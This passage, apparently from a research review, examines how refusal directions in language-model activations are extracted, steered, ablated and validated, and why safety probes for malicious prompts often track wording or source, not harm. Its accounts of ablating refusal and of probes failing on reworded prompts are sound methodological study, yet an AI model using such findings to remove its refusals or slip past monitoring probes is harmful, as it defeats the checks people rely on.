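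They also measured the model's output scores directly, this time adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector. This changed the scores by 54 to 105 per cent as much as steering did, so it clearly affected later layers. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that this change was smaller than the distance between the scores under the steering vector and those under a random vector of equal length. But two perpendicular vectors of equal length are $\sqrt2$ times that length apart, so if the scores changed in proportion to distance, the ratio of the change to the distance between the two sets of scores would be 0.71. The measured ratios were 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen. In Llama they were 0.47 to 0.68, largely because steering had a bigger effect than the perpendicular vector.

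These experiments therefore give weak support for exact equivalence, but they illustrate that vectors can affect the output differently even when a classifier for one trait gives them nearly the same score. Likewise, two directions can produce similar refusal rates and still differ in their other effects on the output.

The argument also applies only to what can be learned from outputs, but researchers who extract a refusal direction can observe activations too. If refused and answered requests don't differ along $v_0$, only $v$ can match the observed difference in activations, even if $v$ and $v + v_0$ steer the model identically.

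### From affecting refusal to being the refusal feature

Causal tests can support several claims of increasing strength:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This vector affects refusal | Steering changes refusal more than random vectors of the same length do, without general disruption |
| The model's refusals depend on the component along this vector | Ablation reduces refusals, with little effect on other behaviour |
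| This is the only refusal direction | No other direction affects refusal independently of it |
| This vector is the refusal feature | Ordinary refusals vary along it with harm, topic and wording held fixed, and later layers use that variation |

The 2024 experiments by Arditi and colleagues support the first two claims for the vectors they selected. Testing the third requires searching for other directions that also change refusal, and the independent directions found by Wollschläger and colleagues are evidence against it. To test the fourth, a researcher has to combine interventions with evidence about how activations differ between ordinary prompts.

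Testing behaviours other than refusal can help distinguish some candidate directions. In Gemma-2 9B, ablating Wollschläger and colleagues' trained vector had nearly the same effect on refusal as ablating the difference in means. However, the score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, fell from 61 to 57 with the trained vector and to 53 with the difference in means. The difference in means evidently affects more than refusal. The trained vector is more selective, but its training penalised side effects, so its selectivity doesn't prove that the model uses that vector when it refuses an ordinary request.

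A causal test is more informative when the intervention keeps activations within their ordinary range. A researcher can replace the component along $v$ with its value from a closely matched prompt that the model answers, instead of removing it entirely. In the earlier example, where $v = 0.2f + 0.98m$, ablation removed the entire refusal signal. If the matched prompt has no component along $f$ but the same component along $m$, the replacement changes $v^{\top}x$ only from 5.1 to 4.9. The refusal reading falls from 1 to 0.96, so $v$ captures very little of the difference between the two prompts.

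## Does a high separation score show that refusal has been found?

Researchers often check a refusal direction by scoring new prompts along it and measuring how well the scores separate harmful requests from harmless ones. An AUROC near 1 does not establish that the direction represents refusal, because a direction that mostly tracks the groups' vocabulary, length or source could score just as well.

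### How well text alone separates the groups

Noël tested this on the harmful and harmless prompts that Arditi and colleagues used. A classifier using only word counts separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. Prompt length alone gave 0.799. A direction with an AUROC near 1 on these prompts therefore barely improves on the word-count classifier.

Other collections have similar problems. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained two text classifiers on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca requests, one using words and the other using short character sequences. The classifiers separated new AdvBench requests from XSTest's harmless ones with AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987. XSTest's harmless requests were written to include alarming words, so the classifiers must have used other differences between the collections as well.

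Some concepts are harder to detect from text alone. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), text classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and jailbreak detection, but for sentiment an activation-based method beat the text classifier by 13 points. Researchers therefore need to measure a text baseline for each contrast set.

### Control tasks

A high score can also come from the probe's ability to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. One of their examples is a probe that predicts each word's part of speech from a language model's representation of the word. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag.

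They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control, so its selectivity was 26 points. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The network's accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence that the representation contains grammatical information in an accessible form.

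*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that accuracy on the control depends only on the probe. A representation that makes a word's identity easy to read also makes the word's random tag easier to learn.

For refusal, a control that gives each prompt a random label would miss the main problem, which is that a probe may rely on a shortcut such as prompt length. Random labels can't be predicted for new prompts, so the control would score about 0.5 on them, and a probe that used only prompt length would look highly selective. The control therefore has to preserve the suspected shortcut.

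*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* does this with a control for position. Success is more common at earlier positions in the chains of thought that its probes read, so a probe can use position to predict success. The control shuffles labels only among activations at the same position, which preserves this advantage. All 50 real probes at the layers in the main analysis beat the control, by an average AUROC of 0.28 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

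The equivalent control for refusal would shuffle labels among prompts from the same collection. In the 2024 contrast set, all harmless prompts come from Alpaca and all harmful ones come from other collections. Shuffling within each collection would leave every label unchanged, so the control would match the real probe and selectivity would be zero. No analysis of that contrast set alone can separate harm from the source of the prompts.

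### Directions with scrambled labels

A difference-in-means direction built from one set of prompts and scored on another can't memorise the second set's labels. Noël therefore adapted the control task. He keeps the prompts, estimator, pooling and layer rule the same, and scrambles only the labels that say which side of the contrast each activation belongs to. For $n$ pairs of activations $a_i$ and $b_i$, the scrambled direction is

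$$d(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i)$$

where each $s_i$ is +1 or −1 at random. He then scores this direction on the test prompts with their real labels.

One might expect an AUROC of 0.5, but even a completely random direction usually does better. The score counts distance from 0.5 in either direction, so separating the groups backwards counts as much as separating them correctly. A random direction in $d$ dimensions also picks up a little of the difference $\delta$ between the group means. The expected squared gap along it is $\lVert\delta\rVert^2/d$, and the expected variance within the groups is $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/d$. The dimension cancels when we divide one by the other, which gives

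$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{2\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

In high dimensions, a random direction is therefore nearly perpendicular to $\delta$ but can still partly separate the groups. For the evaluation-awareness test set, Noël's formula predicts an average AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer, and he measured 0.599.

Reporting the best layer raises the baseline further. Suppose that a meaningless direction's AUROC at each layer follows a normal distribution around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.12. Its average distance from 0.5 is then about 0.10, close to what Noël measured. The best of several independent layers would typically score as follows:

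| Independent layers | Median distance from 0.5 at the best layer | Equivalent AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 0.27 | 0.77 |

Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so a model with 30 layers behaves as though it had fewer independent ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, Noël's scrambled directions averaged 0.220 or 0.203, depending on the prompt format. The published score for evaluation awareness in that model was 0.190, lower than both averages.

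### Three cases out of eleven

Noël compared a real direction with its scrambled versions in 11 cases, each for one model and one concept, either evaluation awareness or refusal. Only three of the real directions scored more than two standard deviations above the scrambled average.

The real labels do seem to matter, but a single comparison is often too noisy to show it. The median direction was 1.8 standard deviations above its control, just short of the threshold of two. If the real labels made no difference, the median should be near zero, and usually none of the 11 directions would pass the threshold.

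Refusal scores also hit a ceiling, because the real directions have an AUROC near 1 and the distance from 0.5 can't exceed 0.5. If scrambled directions had an average distance of 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.08, a perfect direction would be only 1.9 standard deviations above them. Failing the test would then mean that the prompts were too easy to separate, whatever the direction represented.

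Scrambled directions may also contain some of the real signal, because the random signs rarely cancel exactly, which leaves a positive or negative multiple of the real difference in each one. If the real difference accounts for a quarter of the paired differences' average squared length, a scrambled direction will typically have a cosine of about 0.5 with it, ignoring sign. The control is therefore hardest to beat when the two groups differ strongly, as harmful and harmless prompts do.

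A direction built from two groups of harmless prompts would avoid this problem, because the two groups don't differ in harmfulness. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) includes a control of this kind in a study of spoken requests.

### "False Sense of Security"

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that probes for malicious prompts learn surface patterns instead of harmfulness. They trained classifiers on the last token's final-layer activation in seven Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The malicious prompts came from seven collections, including AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and the benign ones came from Alpaca, Dolly and two sets of factual questions.

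On new prompts from the training collections, the probes were more than 98 per cent accurate. But simple classifiers that counted words and short word sequences scored between 84 and 100 per cent, and most scored above 95. Wang and colleagues then changed the test prompts:

| Test prompts | Correct label | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench and AdvBench, after training on other collections | Malicious | 0–43% |
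| Dolly, after training on other collections | Benign | 79–95% |
| Malicious prompts with the harmful content replaced | Benign | 8–37% |
| The replaced versions, paraphrased | Benign | 83–100% |

GPT-4o made harmless versions of the malicious prompts by replacing the harmful terms while keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb", for example, became a question about making bread. The probes still classified 63 to 92 per cent of these harmless versions as malicious. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts, the probes mostly classified them as benign.

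These results are good evidence that the probes respond strongly to the form of a prompt, which plausibly explains their failures on unseen collections. The probes in that test learned to separate Alpaca, which is mostly instructions, from BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, which are mostly questions. AdvBench and HarmBench are also mostly instructions, so a probe that had learned to treat questions as malicious would classify AdvBench as benign. Probes on the first layer already reached 94 to 98 per cent accuracy on the training collections, which also suggests that they used a shallow cue such as a final question mark.

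The paraphrasing result is harder to interpret. Alpaca's instructions came from an earlier OpenAI model, so GPT-4o's paraphrases may resemble them in style. The probes might then classify almost any paraphrase as benign, even a harmful one. Paraphrasing the original malicious prompts in the same way would test this.

Accuracy at a fixed threshold also doesn't measure how far the scores moved. Replacing the harmful content could lower every score substantially and still leave most of them above the threshold. An AUROC comparing the original prompts with their harmless replacements would show whether the probes can distinguish them.

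### Do the probes rely on words?

A word classifier's success shows that the prompts can be separated by their words, but not that an activation direction separates them this way. People express harmful requests in words, so even a perfect detector of harm would often agree with a word classifier. To find out whether a direction behaves more like a harm detector or a word classifier, we need prompts on which the two disagree.

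Schwarz built such prompts by pairing harmful requests with legitimate ones on the same topic and with similar phrasing. He used language models to write the pairs and then reviewed them by hand. The main test has 70 pairs:

| Classifier | Training data | AUROC, AdvBench against harmless XSTest | AUROC, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means on activations | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
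| Text only | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.976–0.987 | 0.535–0.567 |
| Probes on activations | Matched pairs | Not reported | 0.980–0.995 |
| Text only, words or characters | Matched pairs | Not reported | 0.954–0.955 |

Much of the original separation disappears on matched pairs, so that part must have come from topic, wording or source. But the activation directions still perform much better than text classifiers trained on the same prompts, so they contain some information about harm that the classifiers didn't learn.

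Matching reduced the differences in wording but did not eliminate them. Text classifiers trained on matched pairs still reached an AUROC of about 0.95, presumably because descriptions of legitimate work have their own vocabulary. The higher scores of the activation probes in the third row therefore do not prove that those probes detect harm either.

The studies' results also differ on how much alarming words matter. Wang and colleagues report that their probes classified 40 to 80 per cent of XSTest's harmless prompts as malicious. Schwarz's directions flagged at most 1.2 per cent of them at the thresholds he set on AdvBench. He used different layers, a different way of combining tokens and, for his main results, a different estimator. Reliance on alarming words therefore depends on the method and isn't inevitable in a linear readout.

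### Does the model lack the concept?

A probe can fail on new prompts because the model doesn't distinguish harmful from harmless requests there, or because the probe learned the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues' results favour the second explanation. When they asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models correctly classified 96.5 to 100 per cent of those in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench.

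This check is less decisive than it looks from the percentages, because alarming words alone are enough to classify most of those prompts. Having the models classify the harmless replacements would be more informative. If the models classified them correctly and the probes did not, the probes would be missing information the models could use.

Schwarz's results also suggest that the score depends on the probe. In three models, probes trained on the 70 matched pairs reached AUROCs of 0.930 to 0.982 on two other sets of matched pairs. The activations therefore contained information that separates the pairs, but the directions from AdvBench and Alpaca captured it poorly. A direction can also rank requests well even when its threshold misclassifies many of them. In Schwarz's main test, the harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 83 to 93 per cent of pairs, yet thresholds set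 on AdvBench flagged 69 to 99 per cent of the harmless requests.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, show that transfer also depends on where researchers read the activation. They followed the user's message with an instruction to classify the request, then tested probes on collections left out of training. The AUROC on these collections rose from 0.74 to 0.93 for one Gemma model, while Llama and Qwen already scored 0.93 and 0.96 without the instruction. The meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", and they do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself.

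### Separation without refusal

A probe that detects harm perfectly may still not have found refusal, because harm can also be detected in base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no chat training. Wang and colleagues' probes were 99.2 to 99.6 per cent accurate in three base models and 99.5 to 99.6 per cent in the chat versions. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) also found that harm was decodable in five base models with a different architecture, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.99. The separation therefore can't depend on training a model to refuse.

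*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* compared directions from the same refusal contrast in OLMo-3 before and after chat training. Each direction was reproducible, with a split-half reliability of 0.99, but the cosine between them was only 0.155. This was above the chance level for directions with matching covariance, so the base model had a weak precursor of the chat model's refusal direction, but most of that direction was new.

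### Decodable information that refusal doesn't use

A direction can also separate prompts at a layer where it has little influence on refusal. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts spoken requests, Foo and Lee measured an AUROC of at least 0.997 at every language-model layer they tested. They then ablated the direction at one layer at a time and measured how much the refusal margin changed. This margin compares the model's scores for refusal openings with its scores for compliance openings. It fell by 7.10 with ablation at layer 16, but by only 0.10 at layer 8.

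The small effect at layer 8 doesn't prove that the information there is irrelevant, because later layers may restore it after ablation. When Foo and Lee ablated the directions at layers 8 to 15 together, the margin fell by 6.01, but that range includes layer 15, which has a large effect on its own. Either way, the AUROC doesn't show at which layers the refusal margin depends on the direction.

The form of the prompts also affected the causal result. Foo and Lee's benign prompts came from fixed templates, while the harmful ones were ordinary requests. When they rebuilt the layer-16 direction with natural benign prompts from XSTest, ablation lowered the margin by only 1.79. Part of the original effect may have come from the difference between templates and ordinary requests, so a successful ablation does not make up for a poorly matched contrast set.

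### Tests that separate the explanations

One useful test crosses harm with alarming wording. Suppose a direction gives four groups of requests these average scores:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming wording | 8 | 5 |
| Plain wording | 4 | 1 |

The usual comparison, between alarming harmful requests and plain harmless ones, gives a gap of 7. Harm adds 3 within each row, and alarming wording adds 4 within each column. This direction would separate these two groups well, although it responds more to wording than to harm. To test for refusal as well, a researcher would compare refused and answered requests within each of the four groups.

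Another test is to score the direction on prompts from sources that were not used to build it or choose its layer. Both the harmful and the harmless prompts should come from new sources, since otherwise a high score could reflect features of a familiar collection. Reporting both AUROC and accuracy at the original threshold would show whether the direction no longer ranks the prompts correctly or the scores have only shifted.

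If a direction fails these tests, the researcher can train a new probe on some of the matched prompts and test it on matched prompts from another source. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain a usable distinction that the original direction missed. If it fails, that is evidence that the distinction isn't linearly readable at that layer and token, though it could still be readable elsewhere. The researcher should also run the same transfer test on word classifiers, because *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) points out that even prompts differing in a single word can be told apart by their words.

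Matched prompts can also improve the probe. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes that detect malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. In applications the probes had seen during training, adding harmless look-alikes to the training data reduced false alarms on look-alikes from 92–98 per cent to 3–16 per cent across six models. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but the share of attacks caught varied with the model and the threshold.

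## How should variation across prompts and methods be reported?

Two refusal directions from the same model can differ because the researcher sampled different prompts of the same kind, or because the researcher changed the kind of prompt or the extraction method. A paper should report these two sources of variation separately, because adding prompts reduces only the first. If a paper gives a single figure for "stability", readers can't tell which source the figure covers.

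### Sampling error within a recipe

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used a bootstrap to measure sampling error in the refusal direction after training base versions of Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests with three training methods. They randomly resampled Arditi and colleagues' set of 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts 64 times, with replacement, and recomputed the direction each time. The cosines stayed above 0.9, except in the early-to-middle layers of the trained Qwen3-8B models, where they were 0.7 to 0.8.

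These figures are higher than a second researcher would get with new prompts, because all the resamples come from the same 256 pairs. Suppose the true difference between the group means has length $L$ and the sampling noise has length $s$, and let $q = s^2/L^2$. In high dimensions, independent noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the true difference, so the cosines are roughly:

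| Vectors compared | Cosine | $q=0.1$ | $q=0.5$ | $q=2$ | Pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent samples | $1/(1+q)$ | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Two bootstrap resamples | $(1+q)/(1+2q)$ | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| One resample and the full sample | $\sqrt{(1+q)/(1+2q)}$ | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

Even pure noise therefore gives a bootstrap cosine of 0.5 between two resamples, or 0.71 between a resample and the full-sample direction. A bootstrap cosine of 0.9 corresponds to a cosine between independent samples of 0.89 in the first case and 0.77 in the second. For a bootstrap cosine of 0.75, as in Qwen3-8B, the equivalents are 0.67 and 0.22. A paper that reports bootstrap cosines should say which comparison it made, or instead give the cosine between directions from separate halves of the prompts.

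The bootstrap also varies only the prompts. In the later layers of Gemma-2 9B, the cosine between the directions from two of the training methods fell from 0.8 to 0.72. Prompt sampling probably doesn't explain all of this drop, but the bootstrap can't measure how much the direction would change if the researchers repeated the training with another random seed.

Rerunning a model can also change the contrast set. Nguyen and colleagues ran one trained Gemma model twice with matching settings, and 18 of the 256 harmless prompts switched from refused to answered. This would affect a contrast between refused and answered harmless prompts, but not one between harmful and harmless prompts. Researchers who group prompts by the model's behaviour should report how many change groups when they rerun the model.

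Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, wrote new prompts to avoid overlap between resamples, building five sets of 11 harmless and 11 harmful requests each. They extracted directions from Llama-3.1 8B at the last token. Averaged over layers 22 to 30, the ten pairs of directions had a mean cosine of 0.939 (range 0.888 to 0.974). This is high for such small samples and consistent with the cosines of 0.96 to 0.99 that Joad and colleagues found with 32 prompts per group. Huang and colleagues caution that they tested only one model and haven't established that scores based on these directions would rank other models consistently.

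Braun uses a different within-recipe statistic, directional agreement, which is the average cosine between the final vector and each prompt pair's activation difference. It can be low even when the direction is precise. If directional agreement is 0.3, the noise in one pair has about ten times the squared length of the common difference. Averaging 128 pairs divides the noise's squared length by 128, so directions from two separate samples of that size would still have a cosine of about 0.93. Low directional agreement therefore means the average describes individual prompts poorly, which may matter for steering, but it doesn't mean the researcher needs more prompts.

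### Why stable directions can disagree

Suppose a measured direction has three perpendicular components. One is common to every recipe and accounts for 55 per cent of the squared length, one is specific to the recipe and accounts for 35 per cent, and the remaining 10 per cent is sampling noise. Two directions from new samples of the same recipe share the first two components, so their cosine is 0.90. Two directions from different recipes share only the first, so their cosine is 0.55. With unlimited prompts the noise disappears, and the cosines rise to 1 and 0.61. The recipe-specific component raises the within-recipe cosine because it is the same in every sample.

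Huang and colleagues found a mean cosine of 0.939 across five prompt sets, while Joad and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.10 between a harmful-versus-harmless contrast and a contrast of refused and answered harmless prompts. These results are compatible because all five of Huang and colleagues' sets compare harmful requests with harmless ones, so any effect of harm itself is in every direction. They call the result a refusal direction because of how they use it, and explicitly don't assume that it isolates refusal from the recognition of harm. Noël's framings show the same pattern, with almost perfect agreement within a pair of framings and much lower agreement between pairs.

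A low cosine is also hard to interpret without a stability figure. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) extracted directions from harmful and harmless requests in several languages. At layer 30, the Belarusian direction was close to the English one, but the Bashkir direction had a cosine of about −0.01 with the English one. The harmful and harmless Bashkir prompts also barely separated at that layer. Their silhouette score, which is 1 for tight, distant clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.046, compared with 0.356 for English. A contrast that weak may give a very noisy difference in means, so the near-zero cosine could come from noise rather than a different direction. The Bashkir refusal signal also peaked at about layers 35 to 40, so someone who read only the layer-30 cosine might conclude that the model has no comparable signal in Bashkir.

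### Correcting a cosine for noise

Sampling noise makes both vectors longer but, on average, adds nothing to their dot product, so it lowers the cosine between them. If $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the within-recipe cosines, measured on independent samples, the cosine without noise is approximately

$$\cos_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\cos(a, b)}{\sqrt{r_a\, r_b}}$$

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses the same relationship for correlations between models. With a cosine of 0.55 between two recipes and within-recipe cosines of 0.90 and 0.80,

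$$\frac{0.55}{\sqrt{0.90 \times 0.80}} = \frac{0.55}{0.85} \approx 0.65$$

The observed cosine falls short of 1 by 0.45. Noise explains 0.10 of that, and the remaining 0.35 is a difference between the recipes.

All three cosines must come from samples of the same size. Researchers often measure $r_a$ and $r_b$ by splitting the prompts in half but compute $\cos(a,b)$ from the full sets, which have less noise. The Spearman–Brown formula converts a half-sample cosine $r$ to its full-sample equivalent:

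$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

If 0.90 and 0.80 were half-sample values, the full-sample values would be 0.95 and 0.89, and the corrected cosine would be 0.60 instead of 0.65. Because any single split is arbitrary, researchers usually average over many splits, as *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes.

The correction assumes that the noise in each measurement is uncorrelated with both true signals and with the noise in the other measurement, as *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) states for a similar statistic. Two recipes that share a set of harmless prompts violate the second condition, because the same sampling error enters both directions. Suppose two true directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and the noise in each group's mean has a squared length of 0.1. With a shared harmless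 group, the corrected cosine would be 0.10 instead of zero.

Shared sources can have a much larger effect. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) extracted emotion directions from recordings by ten speakers and found that roughly a third of the apparent similarity between two emotions came from using the same speakers for both. When it compared directions from separate groups of speakers, "angry" had a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with "surprise". Because these two values are so close, they suggest that the method can hardly tell the two emotions apart. Comparing 0.60 with the maximum of 1 would instead suggest that the directions are clearly different.

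*From Stories to Features* (2026) uses a good method for such comparisons. It split the stories for each of 1,036 concepts into two halves, built a vector from each half, and always compared a concept's vector from one half with its nearest neighbour's vector from the other. The distance between each concept and its nearest neighbour was at least 2.4 times the estimated noise in the concept's own direction. A refusal study can do the same by giving each recipe its own prompts, or by comparing the direction from the first half of one recipe's prompts with the direction from the second half of the other's.

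The halves also have to be independent. If a contrast set contains several paraphrases of each request, all paraphrases of one request should go into the same half. Otherwise, the within-recipe cosine will be too high and the correction too small. The correction becomes unreliable when within-recipe cosines are very low. If both are 0.2, it multiplies the observed cosine and any error in it by five. The correction also removes only sampling noise, so any confounds remain.

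*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses a further check that doesn't depend on the correction. It subtracts one direction from another and scores new cases along the difference. If both directions estimate the same vector, their difference is only noise, and the AUROC on new cases should be about 0.5. A researcher could apply this check to the directions from two refusal recipes. If their difference reliably ranked new prompts by length or topic, that would show that the two directions differ in how much they reflect length or topic.

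### Splitting the variance of a score

Besides comparing refusal directions by cosine, researchers use them to produce scores, such as an AUROC for each model. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963 to study the reliability of measurements, splits the variance of such scores among the choices used to produce them. The models being compared are the objects of measurement here. The choices that could have been different, such as the framing and the test items, are called facets.

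Researchers should treat a facet as random or fixed depending on the conclusion they want to draw. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains that a facet is random when its tested values stand for a larger set, so the conclusion should hold for other values too. For example, framing is a random facet if the researcher wants to know which model scores higher in general, and a fixed facet if the researcher only wants to know how the models behave with one company's system message.

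For $k$ framings and $n$ blocks of test items, Noël gives the reliability of a comparison between models as

$$E\rho^2(k,n) = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{mw}^2}{k} + \dfrac{\sigma_{mi}^2}{n} + \dfrac{\sigma_{res}^2}{kn}}$$

Here $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance between models after averaging over framings and items. The model-by-framing interaction, $\sigma_{mw}^2$, is large when differences between models depend strongly on the framing. The model-by-item interaction is $\sigma_{mi}^2$, and $\sigma_{res}^2$ is the remaining variance. If each combination of model, framing and item block has only one score, the residual includes both the three-way interaction and random error, and no analysis can separate them.

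A framing that raises every model's score equally doesn't appear in the formula because it leaves the ranking unchanged, but it does matter for claims about one model's absolute score. For those claims, a second coefficient, $\Phi$, counts these shared shifts as error and is therefore usually lower, as *A Multi-Faceted Approach to Scrutinizing the Reliability of a Measure* (2017) notes.

Suppose the variance is 1 for models, 4 for model-by-framing, 0.3 for model-by-item and 2 for the residual. Then:

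| Framings | Item blocks | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.81 |

Using ten times as many items barely improves reliability, because most of the error comes from the framing. If the framing were fixed, the model-by-framing variance would count as a real difference between models, and one framing with one block of items would have a reliability of 5/7.3, or 0.68. The data can therefore support a conclusion about one system message but be nearly useless for ranking models in general.

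*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) gives the conventional reliability thresholds as 0.80 for decisions about individuals and 0.70 for decisions about groups. One of its measures reached only 0.60 because nearly all the models scored close to the maximum. A low coefficient can therefore mean that the models hardly differ, even if the measurement is precise. The Python package *GeneralizIT* (2024) runs this analysis, estimating the variance components and projecting reliability for other numbers of framings and items.

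### Noël's estimates

Noël applied this method to evaluation-awareness scores in four Qwen2.5 models, using his 36 pairs of framings and four blocks of test items. Differences between models accounted for 0.8 per cent of the variance. A comparison based on one pair of framings and one sample of items had a reliability of 0.018. The model-by-framing variance was 13.4 times the model-by-item variance, so unlimited items would raise the reliability only to 0.021.

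Averaging over framings also narrowed the range of scores across these four models, from 0.102 for the published scores to 0.023 for the averages over the 36 pairs.

If the models really differed as much as the published scores imply, which Noël calls the charitable reading, about nine framings would be enough for a reliability of 0.80. With the much smaller difference he measured, no number of framings would be enough, because reliability levels off at 0.541 with four item blocks. By his formula, four times as many items would raise that ceiling to about 0.83, so a good comparison might need many more framings and items.

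He also shows that the 36 pairs shouldn't count as 36 independent framings, because each framing appears in six of them. Treating the pairs as independent gives a reliability of 0.629 for the full design, compared with 0.257 when the analysis accounts for the shared framings. The same error could easily occur in a refusal study that pairs several instructions to refuse with several instructions to comply.

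In a separate design, Noël varied details that published descriptions leave out, including which layers to search for the best score, whether to drop whitespace-only tokens, whether to shorten long prompts, and how the prompt file marks the end of a line. He tried 12 combinations, all consistent with the published description, and they accounted for 27.5 per cent of the variance, more than any other component. The reliability of the model comparison was 0.526 with these details fixed and 0.041 when the conclusion had to hold across them. During the project, a change in line endings alone reversed the sign of one of his main results.

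These numbers shouldn't be applied to refusal. They come from one preprint about evaluation awareness, and its main design has only four models from one family. Framing probably matters less for the 2024 refusal method, which uses the same template on both sides of the contrast. Noël also wrote the framings himself for the study, so they may vary more or less than those other researchers would choose.

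Repeating the analysis on other models gave very different estimates. The reliability, calculated in the same way for each family, was 0.012 for Qwen2.5, 0.067 for six Qwen3 models and 0.263 for four OLMo-2 models. In every family, the model-by-framing variance was larger than the variance between models, so this qualitative finding is better supported than any of the coefficients.

Reliability coefficients are uncertain when estimated from few models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used five models to estimate the reliability of a set of safety benchmarks at 0.251, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 0.879. The estimate also depends on which models are included. In Noël's comparison across model families, adding a fourth family raised the reliability from almost zero to 0.640. He attributes the increase to the new family containing only small models, which made the families easier to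 tell apart, rather than to better measurement.

A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. In seven models, subtracting the average score of scrambled-label controls and dividing by the controls' spread raised the score's reliability from 0.12 to 0.48. But two of the four Qwen2.5 models scored below their controls, so the adjusted score partly reflected how much worse their directions did than directions from scrambled labels.

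### What to report

Generalizability theory works on scores, so it can't replace a comparison of the vectors themselves. A paper that introduces or uses a refusal direction should cover both:

| Item | What to report | Matters most for |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and framings | Source and number of prompts in each group; full text of every framing and system message | All uses |
| Cell of the contrast | Whether each side is harmful or harmless, and refused or answered; how the study identifies refusals | Detecting refusal |
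| Layer and token | Exact position and chat template; the selection rule; how often resampling changes the choice | Steering, comparing models |
| Estimator | Formula or training procedure, including rescaling, penalty and random seed | Detecting refusal, steering |
| Within-recipe stability | Cosine between directions from separate halves, with the number of prompts | Comparing recipes |
| Cosines between recipes | A matrix covering every pair, before and after noise correction | Claims about the model's refusal feature |
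| Control score | Score of scrambled-label directions under the same layer rule, with its spread | Detecting refusal, comparing models |
| Steering and ablation | Results for each recipe, on harmful and harmless requests, with strengths and side effects | Steering |
| Released vectors | The vectors, prompt files and code, with layers and tokens labelled | Reanalysis, comparing models |

One matrix can hold the stability figures and the cosines between recipes. In this invented example, the diagonal shows each recipe's within-recipe cosine, the upper right shows observed cosines, and the lower left shows corrected ones:

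| | Harmful v. harmless | Refused v. answered, harmless | Forced replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful v. harmless | **0.90** | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Refused v. answered, harmless | 0.65 | **0.80** | 0.40 |
| Forced replies | 0.32 | 0.46 | **0.95** |

The forced-reply direction is the most stable of the three but the least similar to the other two, so a paper that reported only stability would make it look like the best choice.

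A paper that chooses its layer by searching for the highest score should also report how much that choice varies. In Noël's reanalysis of another study, resampling the test items typically moved the best layer across 26 per cent of the network, and in one case across 83 per cent. A histogram of the chosen layers would show this variation.

A direction is useful for detecting refusal if its score follows refusal on new prompts. Its similarity to other directions matters little, since nearly perpendicular directions can separate refused from answered requests about equally well. Readers therefore need to know the cell of the contrast, the sources of the prompts and the control score. A detector built from harmful and harmless requests might work well on ordinary harmful prompts but miss most over-refusals, and readers could anticipate this only from the description of the contrast.

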